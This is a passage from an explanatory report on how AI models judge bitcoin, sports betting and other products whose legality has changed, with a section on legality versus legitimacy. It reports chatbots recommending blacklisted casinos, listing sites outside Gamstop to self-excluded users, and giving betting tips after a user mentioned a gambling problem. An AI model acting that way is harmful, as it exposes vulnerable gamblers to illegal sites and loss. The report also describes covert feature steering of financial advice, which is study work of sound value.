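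Each model ranked the listed instruments from 1 (best) to 8 (worst) under eight frames, or descriptions of what the money was for. It repeated the ranking ten times per frame, with the instruments in a different order each time.

| Frame | Bitcoin's mean rank | Bitcoin in the top three (%) | Bitcoin above the Treasury bill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve asset | 6.11 | 2 | 1 |
| Store of value | 5.38 | 25 | 19 |
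| Reliable money | 5.01 | 9 | 10 |
| Medium of exchange | 3.57 | 58 | 90 |
| Portfolio diversifier | 3.10 | 66 | 69 |
| Investment return | 3.02 | 77 | 89 |
| Crisis or capital controls | 1.51 | 97 | 97 |
| Autonomous economic agent | 1.20 | 100 | 100 |

Some of this variation is reasonable. Someone whose government has frozen bank transfers has different needs from a central bank choosing reserves, and people don't buy groceries with Treasury bills, so bitcoin's rank should depend on the question. This means no single number can summarize a model's assessment of bitcoin, and a researcher who reports only one framing can make the same model look hostile or enthusiastic.

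Small changes to the list of instruments can also change the ranking. Asked which instruments are most reliable as money, Claude Opus 4.7 gave bitcoin a mean rank of 2.6 in the main audit. In a supplementary test, Wu replaced the share fund and real estate with PayPal and Alipay balances, and the same model put bitcoin at 6.6. Replacing two items can lower bitcoin by at most two places, so the model must also have ranked it lower against the instruments that stayed on the list. The ten repetitions do little to detect this kind of instability, because Wu varied only the order of the list and used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable.

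### Attributes and names

Wu also tested whether models ranked bitcoin by its reputation or its properties. Each instrument came with a profile of eight yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is legal tender, has government backing, is easy to sell or has a fixed supply. In one condition, Wu replaced the names with "Instrument 1" to "Instrument 8". In another, the names stayed but bitcoin and the Treasury bill swapped profiles, so the prompt described a government-backed bitcoin and a decentralized Treasury bill. A third kept bitcoin's profile but called it "Bitstone", an invented name unlikely to appear in a model's training data as a kind of money.

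Wu concludes that an instrument's name has little effect on its rank. Removing the names never moved bitcoin by more than one place in the pooled comparison. Bitstone also ranked close to bitcoin, averaging 5.5 against 4.9. Models gave better ranks to instruments with government backing, legal-tender status and a long history, and worse ranks to those with a fixed supply and no central issuer.

An instrument's name seems to matter little when its description agrees with what the model has learned, and more when the two conflict. When the names were hidden, replacing bitcoin's profile with the Treasury bill's raised its average rank across the nine models from 5.4 to 3.2. When the word "Bitcoin" was visible, the same change raised it only from 4.9 to 4.5. GPT-4.1 ranked the instrument with the Treasury profile at 3.0 when it had no name and at 5.1 when it was called Bitcoin. A change in the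 law creates this kind of conflict. If a model learned that a product was illegal and a user then describes it as licensed, the name may pull the answer toward the old judgment.

But the swap was deliberately false, and a model has some reason to distrust a prompt that describes bitcoin as government-backed. The eight attributes also didn't include legal status. "Legal tender" means money that a creditor must accept for a debt, not something that people may lawfully own or trade. Because the attributes come in bundles, Wu also can't isolate the effect of government backing.

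### A bitcoin feature inside one model

Wu looked for the stance inside one open model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a short list of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable subject. Wu compared thousands of features on texts about bitcoin, other crypto, ordinary finance and unrelated subjects. One feature stood out, and on new prompts it was active for all 45 about bitcoin and for only 3 of the 50 others, weakly each time.

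Wu then strengthened or weakened that feature while Gemma divided a budget among nine instruments for 324 invented investors. With the feature unchanged, Gemma put 8.5 percent of the average portfolio in bitcoin. Strengthening the feature raised this by 5.2 percentage points, and weakening it lowered it by 4.6 points. None of 50 randomly chosen features had as large an effect. The extra bitcoin mostly replaced other crypto, so total crypto holdings barely rose. Weakening the feature, however, cut total crypto from 22 to 16 percent.

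The intervention shows that someone with access to a model's weights could shift its financial advice without changing the prompt, and the answers would still read fluently. It doesn't show that Gemma uses this feature when nobody intervenes. The effect also doesn't carry over reliably to other models, since the equivalent feature in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had hardly more effect than a random one.

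Gemma 3 27B ranked bitcoin low as reliable money (6.3 out of 8), yet many of its untouched portfolios held a good deal of crypto. It gave crypto more than 15 percent in 33 of 108 portfolios for investors with a low tolerance for risk, and more than 20 percent in 60 of 108 for investors who needed the money within a year. The list of options may have encouraged this, because three of the nine were bitcoin, ether and a stablecoin.

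### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's claim

On 3 March, three months before Wu's audit, the Bitcoin Policy Institute announced in a press release, *Study* (2026), that AI models "overwhelmingly prefer" bitcoin and other digital money to traditional currency. The institute had put 28 scenarios to 36 models nine times each, for 9,072 answers. The institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?* reports that models chose bitcoin in 48.3 percent of answers, stablecoins in 33.2 percent and ordinary currency or bank money in 8.9 percent.

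The institute has an interest in the result. It calls itself nonpartisan, but it exists to study bitcoin and similar networks, and it concluded from the models' answers that AI agents will need more bitcoin payment infrastructure. One of the four authors was previously policy director at BTC Inc, and another led a senator's work on bitcoin policy. These ties are a reason to read the method closely, and readers can do so because the institute published its instructions to the models.

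The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Methodology* prints in full the system prompt given to every model. The prompt described the model as an autonomous agent managing its own resources in a digital economy, and instructed it to judge each kind of money on properties including "censorship resistance" and "counterparty risk", the risk that whoever owes you money fails to pay. No prompt mentioned bitcoin, but three of the seven scenarios about saving called for something that did not depend on any single institution or country, which rules out a bank deposit and counts heavily against the dollar.

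Wu's table explains much of the headline. Bitcoin ranks first or nearly first when the model is given the role of an autonomous agent. When Wu asked about a store of value without that role, bitcoin's mean rank was 5.38, whereas the institute's agents chose bitcoin in 79.1 percent of the saving scenarios. Both studies can be accurate reports of models' answers. The institute lists the framing of its system prompt among the study's limitations, though the press release describes the scenarios as "designed to be neutral".

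The claim about "digital" money also depends on how one classifies dollar-pegged stablecoins. The institute counted them as digital, so a model that picked a stablecoin was counted as choosing digital over traditional money. If one groups stablecoins with currency and bank money instead, that group totals 42 percent, not far behind bitcoin's 48.

Framing does not explain all the differences in the answers, though. All 36 models read the same prompts, yet Anthropic's models chose bitcoin in 68 percent of answers on average and OpenAI's in 26 percent. Something in the companies' training text or post-training must differ, perhaps including the rules each company sets for its models, but neither study can identify what. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose bitcoin only 18.3 percent of the time even in the role of an agent, whereas Wu found that bitcoin reached the top three in every ranking under that frame.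 Part of this difference probably comes from the options, because Wu's list contained no stablecoins and GPT-5.2 chose stablecoins more often than anything else.

The two studies mainly asked what a self-employed computer program would do with its earnings, which is not quite what people ask a chatbot about their own savings. Wu also ran a small check with open-ended requests for advice. Gemma 3 27B did not discuss bitcoin substantially in any of ten answers until Wu strengthened the bitcoin feature, and even then it never recommended bitcoin first.

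### Portfolio advice

Studies of investment advice use questions closer to those a customer would ask. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) collected portfolio recommendations from 32 models for 64 invented investors, who differed in risk preference, home country, gender, experience and interest in sustainability. The models generally gave suitable advice, adjusting each portfolio's risk to the investor. Larger models made more of these adjustments than smaller ones. The researchers found no discrimination by gender, but some results were consistent with home bias, the human tendency to invest too much in one's own country.

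The recommended portfolios would also have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones. This comparison may overstate the models' skill if their training text covered the same years, because they may have learned which investments did well.

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, however, conclude in *Biased echoes* that models reinforce private investors' biases and increase the risk of their portfolios. Both findings can be true. A portfolio may suit an investor's stated appetite for risk and still be less diversified than it should be, and a model that follows what customers say will also follow their mistakes. The title of *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) points to another problem. When products compete for customers, even a mild bias toward particular ones could move a lot of money.

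Suitability is a better standard than a ranking for judging crypto advice, because the right share of bitcoin differs between a 25-year-old with secure work and someone who needs the money next spring. By that standard, the large allocations Gemma recommends to short-term investors look worse than its unfavorable assessment of bitcoin as money.

### Betting tips and problem gambling

Reporters found chatbots too accommodating about gambling. Investigate Europe's *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* describes tests in several European countries. When asked for online casinos with the "best bonuses and fast payouts", ChatGPT gave Greek users a list of ten casinos and praised the casinos' features. All ten were on the Greek regulator's blacklist. Microsoft's Copilot recommended unlicensed casinos in Austria.

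In Britain, the same reporters, working with The Guardian, put six prompts about unlicensed casinos to Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Gemini. All five could be led to recommend illegal sites, and some suggested ways around safeguards against gambling harm, according to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026). ChatGPT listed casinos outside Gamstop, the British scheme through which people bar themselves from every licensed gambling site, so its answer could help people who had signed up to the scheme gamble again.

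The British prompts were about unlicensed casinos, so they measure how a chatbot responds to a user who is already interested in them. The Greek request was more ordinary, which makes the result more worrying. Six prompts can show that a failure happens, but are too few to show how often.

Paulo Dimas, the head of a Portuguese research organization, argues in Investigate Europe that grey-market casinos publish so much promotional material that models learn its language from their training text. This is plausible, and if it is right, a model's stance can depend on how much a seller publishes as well as on what the law was at the cutoff. The reporters did not test whether the chatbots were instead repeating promotional pages from a fresh web search.

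Some of the answers also warned users to follow local law. Those answers would score as cautious on a count of warnings but reckless on a count of recommendations, so any measure of stance has to record the two separately.

There is even less evidence on problem gambling. A reporter for the technology site CNET asked ChatGPT and Gemini for sports betting advice, then asked a question that mentioned a gambling problem, then asked for betting advice again. Both chatbots gave it without acknowledging the gambling problem, according to Tulane Freeman News' *CNET* (2025). Yumei He, a management scientist at Tulane University, told him that the models had probably given the first betting request more weight than the question that mentioned the problem. Mentioning the problem first or lengthening the conversation could test this explanation, but one reporter's trial cannot rule out others.

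*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) measured how models bet for themselves in simulated games, not what they tell users about gambling. A model that chases its own losses at a slot machine might still give a user sensible advice.

None of these tests included questions about Kalshi or Polymarket. The results for bitcoin and casinos therefore can't show what models say about prediction markets, or whether they treat event contracts more like investments or more like gambling.

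### Comparisons between versions

The Bitcoin Policy Institute compares models of different ages. Among Anthropic's models, the share of answers choosing bitcoin was 41.3 percent for Claude 3 Haiku, 82.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 89.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 91.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The institute interprets this as a rule that smarter models prefer bitcoin more strongly.

The series mixes differences in size with differences in version, because Haiku is Anthropic's small model, Sonnet its middle one and Opus a large one. Only the first step compares models in the same size tier. The trend reversed with the next Opus release, Claude Opus 4.6, which chose bitcoin in 76.6 percent of answers, almost 15 percentage points less than its predecessor. GPT-5.2 also scored below the average for OpenAI's models, which would be unexpected if more intelligent models generally favored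 bitcoin.

Wu's audit includes another pair of related models, two open Google models of similar size. Bitcoin's mean rank as reliable money rose from 6.3 in Gemma 3 27B to 5.2 in the later Gemma 4 31B. The unnamed instrument with bitcoin's profile also rose, from 6.2 to 5.7, so perhaps half of bitcoin's rise has nothing to do with its name.

These comparisons show that stances can differ between releases, sometimes by a lot, but they can't explain why. A newer model is trained on later text, and it has usually also had different post-training. Neither study was designed to track a stance across successive training cutoffs while holding other factors constant, and neither examined a product whose legal status changed between the cutoffs of two models it tested.

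### How a researcher could test for frozen stances

A suitable test could start with pairs of questions about the same product. One question asks for a fact, such as whether Missouri licenses online sportsbooks. The other asks for a judgment: "I live in Missouri and I'm thinking of opening an account with an online sportsbook. Is that a reasonable thing to do?" If a newer model corrects the fact but not the judgment, the stance may be frozen. A model that gets both wrong may only lack information.

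Each pair should appear in several frames, because Wu found that the frame can move bitcoin from near the bottom of a list to the top. For betting, the person asking might be a customer, a worried parent, a journalist or a compliance officer. The mix of frames must stay the same for every model version, or a change in the questions will look like a change in the model.

Tests should also vary the name, as with Bitstone. A researcher could describe Kalshi's contracts, fees and federal registration but call the company Tarnbridge, after checking that no such exchange exists. If the model recommends caution only for Kalshi, the caution comes from what it has learned about Kalshi. If it recommends equal caution for both, the caution applies to products of this kind in general. Following the swapped profiles in Wu's audit, researchers could also add cases where the description contradicts the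 product's reputation, for instance by stating truthfully that a once-banned product now has a licence.

Each question should be asked with and without a date. Phan and Nguyen's results on Vietnamese provinces suggest that the date should go in the question itself, since models often ignored one in the system prompt. Another version would state the current law, for example that Missouri issues licences. If a model then drops its warning, the warning was due to a missing fact, which a web search could supply; otherwise it has another cause.

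The versions themselves should be successive releases of one family at about the same size, Opus against Opus and not Haiku against Opus. Even so, the researcher will be comparing finished products, and several things besides the training text can change between them:

- **Post-training.** A company may teach a new model to give fewer warnings about everything. Its answers on betting would soften without any connection to betting law.
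- **System prompts.** These can change overnight and are often unpublished. Testing through the developer interface, where the researcher writes the instructions, avoids most of this, but then the results describe the model and not the app that people use.
- **Silent updates.** A company can put a new model behind an old name. A researcher should use version numbers fixed to a date where they exist, test old and new versions in the same week, and keep every answer, because companies withdraw old models and nobody can question them afterwards.

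The main test has to run with web search off and use the same grader throughout. The Bitcoin Policy Institute had one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classify every answer, which keeps the categories consistent within a study. Over several years that grader would become outdated or unavailable, so the researcher would need to save the old answers, regrade the whole collection with one model, and have people check a sample.

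The best-controlled test of how training text affects a model's answers compares models whose text stops at different years. A laboratory could train one model on text up to the end of 2023 and another on text up to the end of 2025, with the same design, amount of text and post-training. If the second model's answers were less cautious about crypto, the difference would come from what people wrote in those two years, or from chance in training, which the laboratory could estimate by training each model more than once. Comparing commercial releases cannot isolate the effect of the text in this way.

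Such models are expensive, so they will tend to be small, and a small model's attitudes may not resemble those of a large one. The text is also hard to date. A page first published in 2022 may have been rewritten in 2025, so the earlier model could learn later opinions from it. The later model may have been trained on less text about 2025 than its cutoff suggests, because new web crawls contain old pages, as Cheng's group found. The post-training examples also need careful dating, since examples written in 2026 can teach both models the attitudes of 2026.

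### A worked example with made-up data

A hypothetical model has two versions, one with a training cutoff in mid-2025, before Missouri's sports betting market opened, and one with a cutoff in mid-2026. In December 2026, a researcher asks each version about online sportsbooks in Missouri and in New Jersey, where they have been lawful since 2018. The researcher uses 50 wordings of each question and keeps search off.

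The researcher scores caution from 0 to 3. An answer gets 0 if it helps without a warning, 1 if it helps and mentions a specific risk, 2 if it advises against using the product, and 3 if it refuses or calls the product a scam. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Made-up results | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly that Missouri licenses online betting | 10% | 90% |
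| Says correctly that New Jersey does | 96% | 98% |
| Mean caution, Missouri | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Mean caution, New Jersey | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Between versions, the model's caution fell by 0.4 both for Missouri, whose new law the later version had learned, and for New Jersey, where nothing had changed. It is therefore more likely that the company trained the later version to warn less than that learning the new law made it less cautious about Missouri.

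To remove that general shift, the researcher subtracts New Jersey's score from Missouri's in each version:

- Earlier version: 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6
- Later version: 1.7 − 1.1 = 0.6

The extra caution about Missouri is the same in both versions. It made sense in the earlier version, which treated online betting there as illegal. The later version correctly identifies both states as issuing licences, so the law no longer supports the extra caution. The subtraction cancels out any objection that applies equally in both states, such as the fact that most bettors lose money, so a model can pass without approving of betting.

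The researcher could next replace "Missouri" with "a state that licenses online sportsbooks". If the later version's caution dropped from 1.7 to 1.1, the 0.6 difference would be due to the name, which would make it a fairly pure example of a judgment fixed at training.

Fifty wordings leave some uncertainty. If repeatedly resampling the questions gave a range of −0.2 to +0.2 for the change in extra caution, the researcher could rule out that the 0.6 had disappeared, but not that it had shrunk to 0.4. The test would also need several states that changed and several that did not, rather than one of each, because Missouri might differ from New Jersey in ways unrelated to the date of its law, such as how much local news the model was trained on. It should also include products that became unlawful, such as online rummy for money in India, where a frozen stance would show up as too little caution.

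## Does becoming legal make a product legitimate?

Many people treat a change in a product's legal status as a verdict on the product. They reason that sports betting must be acceptable now that their state licenses it, or that online rummy must have been a racket because India banned it. The first of these arguments, set out in full, runs roughly like this:

1. The product is lawful here now.
2. Whoever made it lawful judged that it deserves acceptance.
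3. That judgment is more reliable than the user's or the model's own.
4. Therefore the product is legitimate.

A model with current information can check whether a product is lawful, but that doesn't settle whether it is legitimate, because judges and lawmakers often change a product's legal status without judging its merits. In *Murphy*, the Supreme Court struck down the federal sports betting statute because Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures. The same reasoning would have applied to a statute about raffles or fireworks. A legislature that considers the merits can also misjudge them.

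A ban also doesn't prove that a product was a scam, because governments often ban products for reasons other than sellers cheating people. Supporters of the 1992 federal law on sports betting wanted to protect the integrity of sport. Utah bans all gambling, however honestly the operator runs it. The SEC repeatedly rejected spot bitcoin funds because it doubted that stock exchanges could catch manipulators. None of these decisions required evidence that a particular seller had lied to customers.

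The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a rule counts as law because officials accept its source, such as a vote in parliament, and not because the rule is good. His natural law critics reply that a grossly unjust rule is defective as law. Even if they are right, a product's legality doesn't show that it is legitimate, because a government can permit something without recommending it, as when it allows adults to spend a month's wages on lottery tickets.

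### Four combinations

Legal status and legitimacy can combine in four ways, and each has real examples.

| | Plausibly legitimate | Doubtful or illegitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | A weather contract that pays a ski resort when too little snow falls | A licensed sportsbook that cuts off customers who win too often |
| Unlawful | A $20 bet on a football game between two friends in Utah | An unlicensed casino that takes bets from Britons who have barred themselves from gambling |

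The table's rows are matters of fact, but its columns need an argument. Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gambling Away Stability* that betting sites often limit or exclude customers who win too much. This leaves the sportsbook with the customers most likely to lose, which is a reason to doubt that it offers a fair contest, although a defender could say that no business has to serve customers who cost it money.

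A product's legal status can also change when the product doesn't. In Tamil Nadu, online rummy for money has gone from lawful to unlawful and back since 2021, as courts and legislators overruled each other. If legal status determined legitimacy, the game's legitimacy would have changed each time, even though its rules stayed the same.

### Reasons to defer to the law

Legal status deserves some weight, chiefly because a licence can change the product. This Week in Gambling's *Americans Say Prediction Markets are Gambling* describes helpline messages in advertisements, age checks and lists of people who have asked to be barred from betting as familiar features of regulated sports betting. A regulator can also audit a licensed company and hear its customers' complaints. A customer of an unlicensed offshore site may have nobody to turn to if the site keeps their deposit. Legal status is therefore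 evidence about a product's merits, though not conclusive evidence.

The philosopher of law Joseph Raz offered a test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) for when to defer to an authority. Roughly, people should follow an authority if it helps them act better on the reasons they already have than their own judgment would. A gambling regulator can inspect a sportsbook's accounts and a customer can't, so the customer should rely on the regulator to judge whether the company holds enough money to pay winners. The regulator has no such advantage in judging whether betting is a good way for this customer to spend a Saturday. Raz thought authority varies in this way with the subject and the person.

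A licence also gives customers only the protections that come with it. In a September 2026 survey by the casino industry's trade group, half the respondents wrongly believed that prediction markets were already licensed as state-regulated sportsbooks. The group's members compete with prediction markets, so it has a motive to publicize this confusion. Still, people who assume that a product has safeguards because it is available may be relying on safeguards that don't exist. Even a real licence can provide weak protection. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Sensible sports betting* (2026) argues that regulation has not kept pace with sports betting and does too little to protect bettors.

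A second reason for deference is that elected legislators answer to voters, while the people who rate a model's answers during training do not. In New Jersey, the voters themselves approved sports betting in 2011. If a model calls betting illegitimate in a state that voted for it, the company has replaced a public decision with its raters' preferences.

The model also serves people who disagree about sports betting. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans increasingly see legal sports betting as a bad thing for society*, 43 percent of American adults said in 2025 that legal sports betting was bad for society, 7 percent said it was good and 50 percent said neither. A model that repeats the law's answer would still take sides, because it would tell a user in Delaware that Kalshi's sports contracts are legitimate and a user in Maryland that they are not. Respect for disagreement is a better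 reason to leave the moral verdict to the user than to copy it from a statute.

### Why legislatures legalize

States legalize sports betting for several reasons, some of which have little to do with whether it is good for bettors. Baker and colleagues list budgets, changing local attitudes and competition from neighbouring states. They also found that economic trends in a state did not predict legalization, and that legislative and court calendars largely determined its exact timing. Because this timing was largely arbitrary, researchers can compare early and late states with less worry that the early ones were already on a different path. For the same reason, the date a state's first betting app opened is poor evidence about the merits of betting, although the state's decision to legalize it at all may still reflect a judgment of those merits.

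Harm from betting can even encourage states to legalize it. Jacob Goss and Daniel Mangrum of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that people drive across state lines to bet. In counties within 15 miles of a legal state, the increase in sportsbook deposits was about 15 percent of the increase in counties where betting was legal. As they explain in *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), a state without legal betting then bears some of the harm but collects none of the tax, which gives it an incentive to legalize. Even if each state responds sensibly to its neighbours, all of them could end up worse off than if none had legalized betting.

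### Mill and Satz on lawful exploitation

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others, so the law must tolerate gambling. He was less sure whether it must also tolerate keeping a gambling-house. In the keeper's favor, if an act is permissible, making a living from it shouldn't be a crime, and people should be as free to encourage gambling as to discourage it. But the keeper profits when others gamble and can't advise them impartially. The state might therefore allow gambling at home or in members' clubs but close public gambling-houses, so that people can choose without pressure from someone who gains by their choice. Mill found considerable force in this argument but would not say whether it justified punishing the keeper when the gambler goes free.

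Mill's principle protects some acts that involve two people because both consent. *John Stuart Mill’s Passage on Pimps and the Limits on Free Speech* makes this point about sex, which Mill discusses in the same passage. The same reasoning seems to cover a willing bettor and a willing bookmaker. But Mill thought society should warn people of danger and not forcibly protect them from it, unless they are children or in a state of excitement "incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". ReadWrite's *US online sports betting survey shows rising concerns* (2026) reports that 60 percent of bettors surveyed in February 2026 said they had chased losses. Some of them were probably in the state Mill described, though the survey can't show how many.

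Betting apps also undermine Mill's suggested compromise. He thought a ban would at least force gambling-houses to operate discreetly, so that only people looking for them would find them. An app lets customers bet at home, and 61 percent of Americans in the same survey said they saw sportsbook advertising at least somewhat often. Mill also thought the state could restrict sellers of alcohol, a lawful product, because they profit from excess. A supporter of legal betting can apply the same reasoning to sportsbooks.

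In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), Debra Satz calls a market noxious when it scores very badly on one or more of four counts: participants who lack information or control, participants who are especially vulnerable, severe harm to individuals, and severe harm to society. The lack of information seems real in betting. In the casino industry's survey, people who used prediction markets rated their investments as no riskier than the stock market or a 30-year mortgage. But Satz was concerned with extreme cases, such as the sale of kidneys, and losing $20 a month on football is not one of them. She also thought that banning a noxious market may leave vulnerable people worse off, so on her view a government can be right to keep a market legal even if it is exploitative.

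### Household finances after legalization

Whether legal sports betting harms people badly enough to count against it is partly an empirical question. Researchers can answer that part unusually well because states legalized at different times. Baker's group used transactions from about 230,000 households to compare changes in states that launched online betting with changes over the same period in states that had not. The study covered 26 launches between August 2018 and September 2023.

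In the group's 2024 draft, the average household's betting deposits rose by about $25 a quarter after legalization, and its net deposits with stockbrokers fell by about 14 percent. Households did not cut back on lottery tickets or online poker. Those with tight finances ran up $368 more credit card debt than other households and overdrew their bank accounts more often. The data did not include bets placed in person or retirement contributions that employers deduct before tax.

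The published version, from 2026, gives different numbers. It covers 184,000 households and puts the fall in net investment at 20 percent, according to BYU's *Legalization of sports betting has led to households saving significantly less money*. Among the heaviest bettors, about 20 cents of each dollar bet came out of savings. The 2024 draft had estimated that each dollar bet reduced investment by just under a dollar, using a method that relied on guessing account holders' gender. In July 2026, Semafor's *Sports betting takes a financial toll* still reported a fall of just over two dollars, which it attributed to a separate study. These estimates don't all describe the same group of bettors, but they show that evidence about a product's merits can go out of date, as its legal status can. A model that has memorized one of the estimates could easily overstate the harm.

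In *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio examined the credit reports of about 7 million people. Average credit scores fell by 0.7 points after a state legalized sports betting in any form, and by about 12 points when a state that already had in-person betting added online betting. Bankruptcies and late payments on car loans and credit cards also rose.

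The 12-point figure is somewhat doubtful. It is an average over everyone, including people who never bet, and Pew found that 10 percent of adults had bet on sports online in the past year. If the whole decline fell on that tenth, they would have lost an average of about 120 points each on a scale that usually runs from 300 to 850. Some bettors may have lost that much, but it is hard to believe as an average. The 0.7-point decline would be 7 points per bettor, which is more plausible.

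Goss and Mangrum's results fall between these extremes. They compared counties where betting was legal with counties at least 60 miles from any state where it was legal. The share of people with a debt at least 90 days overdue started at 10.7 percent and rose by about 0.3 percentage points, and by more than half a point after three years. Only about 3 percent of the population took up betting because of legalization. If all the extra late payments came from those people, and none from existing bettors or bettors' relatives, the new bettors' rate of overdue debt rose by 10 points (0.3 ÷ 0.03), or nearly doubled.

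Two other studies look beyond credit records. *Wagering the Bread Money* (Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer, 2026) estimates that legalization in nine states left 284,000 more households without enough food, an effect that lasted three to five months during football seasons. The study relied on self-reports and had no records of who had bet, as *Legal Sports Betting Linked To Food Insecurity, Study Finds* notes. *Online sports gambling and financial wellbeing in the United States* (Fulford, 2026) surveyed bettors directly and found that online sports gamblers were typically younger and had higher incomes than people who don't gamble. Simply comparing bettors with everyone else could therefore hide financial harm, which is a good reason to compare states over time.

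In Fortune's *Americans are draining stock portfolios to shovel more money into sports betting*, a betting industry representative warns that the pandemic may have distorted the data. Comparing states over the same months deals with much of this problem, because the pandemic also hit states without legal betting, though not always equally. Another representative says that customers regard betting as good value for their entertainment dollars. This is a fair reply to the finding about investment, because an adult may reasonably save less to have more fun, but it is a weaker reply to the findings about overdue debts and food.

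The credit results hold even though some people would have bet illegally under a ban. Credit reports also reflect debts from illegal betting, so the comparison shows how much worse finances became when legal betting was added.

Whether this harm makes sportsbooks illegitimate depends on how you weigh it against the pleasure and freedom of the majority who bet without serious trouble. It also matters who the revenue comes from. Connecticut research led by Rachel Volberg, reported in Fortune, found that 71 percent of the state's legal gambling revenue came from the 7 percent of residents who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. That figure covers all legal gambling, not just sports betting. But an industry that depends on such a group for most of its revenue is much harder to defend than one that earns a little from each of millions of casual customers.

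### Searches for help with gambling

In February 2025, Atharva Yeola and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego published a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that compared internet searches for help with gambling addiction before and after sportsbooks opened. The number of states with a sportsbook grew from 1 in 2017 to 38 in 2024 (HealthDay, 2025). In Pennsylvania, searches were 33 percent above the expected level after in-person sportsbooks opened and 61 percent above it once online betting began, according to CBS News' *Online searches for gambling addiction surge as sports betting expands, study finds*.

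Yeola said that the increases in all eight states the team studied were almost certainly not due to chance. Jeremy Kudon, who heads a sportsbook trade group, objected that searches measure awareness of problem gambling, not how common it is. He has a point, since licensed sportsbooks include helpline numbers in their advertisements, and some of the extra searches may come from people who saw one and sought help earlier as a result. The study is consistent with more addiction, but its result could also partly reflect helpline numbers working as intended. The debt studies are better evidence of harm because helpline advertisements don't cause people to miss car payments.

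### What the public thinks

Public opinion of sports betting worsened as more states legalized it, which would be surprising if legalization expressed a public judgment that betting is acceptable. Pew found that the share of adults who called legal sports betting bad for society rose from 34 percent in 2022 to 43 percent in 2025. The 2025 survey had 9,916 respondents and a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The share more than doubled among men under 30, from 22 to 47 percent, and rose from 23 to 34 percent among people who had bet in the past year. A model that became more favourable to betting with each new state law would have moved away from public opinion during these years.

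Opinion on sports betting varies with the question pollsters ask. In a Sacred Heart University poll from February 2026, nearly three-quarters of 1,500 adults called sports betting socially acceptable, although about two-thirds worried about growing corruption in sport, according to White Plains CNR's *Americans Concerned About Growth of Sports Gambling, Survey Finds* (2026). ReadWrite reports that in the survey on chasing losses, about half of Americans supported legalization nationwide and 67 percent wanted more aggressive regulation. These answers are compatible, since a person can accept a neighbour's weekend bet, oppose a ban and still think the spread of betting apps has been bad for the country.

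The gap between law and opinion is wider for some event contracts. Kalshi has been able to offer election contracts since it beat the CFTC in court. Yet 69 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans opposed using prediction markets to bet on election results, according to *Most Americans oppose betting on elections, government events, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2026). Only 8 percent of Americans supported such bets on US military action.

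Who pays for a poll matters too. *Most Americans Say Prediction Market Sports Betting Could Increase Harm* (2026) reports that 81 percent of adults regard sports betting on prediction markets as gambling. Gambling is Not Investing, which campaigns against these contracts, published the report and commissioned the poll. The result is also weak evidence about whether people consider the contracts legitimate, because 88 percent of respondents in the casino industry's survey considered gambling an acceptable pastime.

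These polls show that a state's decision to license a product is a poor guide to what its residents think of it. They don't settle whether betting is legitimate, because a majority can be wrong about a product just as a legislature can.

### The SEC chair on bitcoin

Public officials sometimes separate legality from legitimacy. When the SEC approved spot bitcoin funds on 10 January 2024, its chair, Gensler, wrote in *Statement on the Approval of Spot Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Products* that "we did not approve or endorse bitcoin". He considered approval the most sustainable course after the SEC lost to Grayscale in court. He described the SEC as "merit neutral", meaning that it checks whether a product meets the legal requirements, not whether it is a good investment.

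Gensler still gave his own opinion, writing that precious metals have industrial and consumer uses, while bitcoin is mainly a speculative, volatile asset that criminals use for ransomware and money laundering. He had just supported approving a fund that held bitcoin. That is consistent with thinking poorly of it, though readers may suspect that he was reluctant to concede anything after losing in court.

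He also explained that under the approval, the funds' sponsors would have to disclose accurate information, the exchanges would need rules against fraud and manipulation, and brokers who recommended the funds would have to follow existing standards of conduct. These protections did not cover bitcoin bought on a crypto exchange. The approval gave investors more reason to trust the funds without changing the case for or against bitcoin itself.

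### What a change in the law should change

When Missouri's licensed sportsbooks opened in December 2025, a model should have changed its answers about whether people there could bet lawfully, and about age checks, complaints, and the tax and legal consequences of betting. If it had advised against betting because Missouri had no licensed operators, it should have dropped that advice unless another reason supported it.

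At the same odds, a customer loses as much on average with a licensed bookmaker as with an unlicensed one. Legalization in Missouri did not weaken the studies of betting and debt, or give people who objected to gambling on religious grounds a new reason to approve of it. A model can still mention the cost of betting and the risk of addiction, provided it would do the same in states that legalized betting years earlier.

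Over time, legalization can change a product's merits indirectly. For example, a state may require sportsbooks to check whether customers can afford their losses, or researchers may find that harm fades after the first few years. A model should then revise its assessment of sportsbooks because of those checks or findings, and be able to cite them.

The same approach works when a government bans a product. After India's ban took effect in May 2026, a model should have stopped telling users there that playing rummy online for money was legal. It had no reason to start calling A23 Rummy a scam, since the ban covered both honest and dishonest operators. Apps that still accept deposits in India deserve more suspicion. Their operators are apparently willing to break the law, and customers who don't receive their winnings may struggle to get help from an Indian regulator or court.

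## How can fraud be told apart from a risky lawful product?

To judge whether a product is a scam, a model has to consider what the seller tells customers and what happens to their money, because neither a licence nor a ban shows whether the seller is lying. American fraud law provides a usable list of things to check.

### From the elements of fraud to four questions

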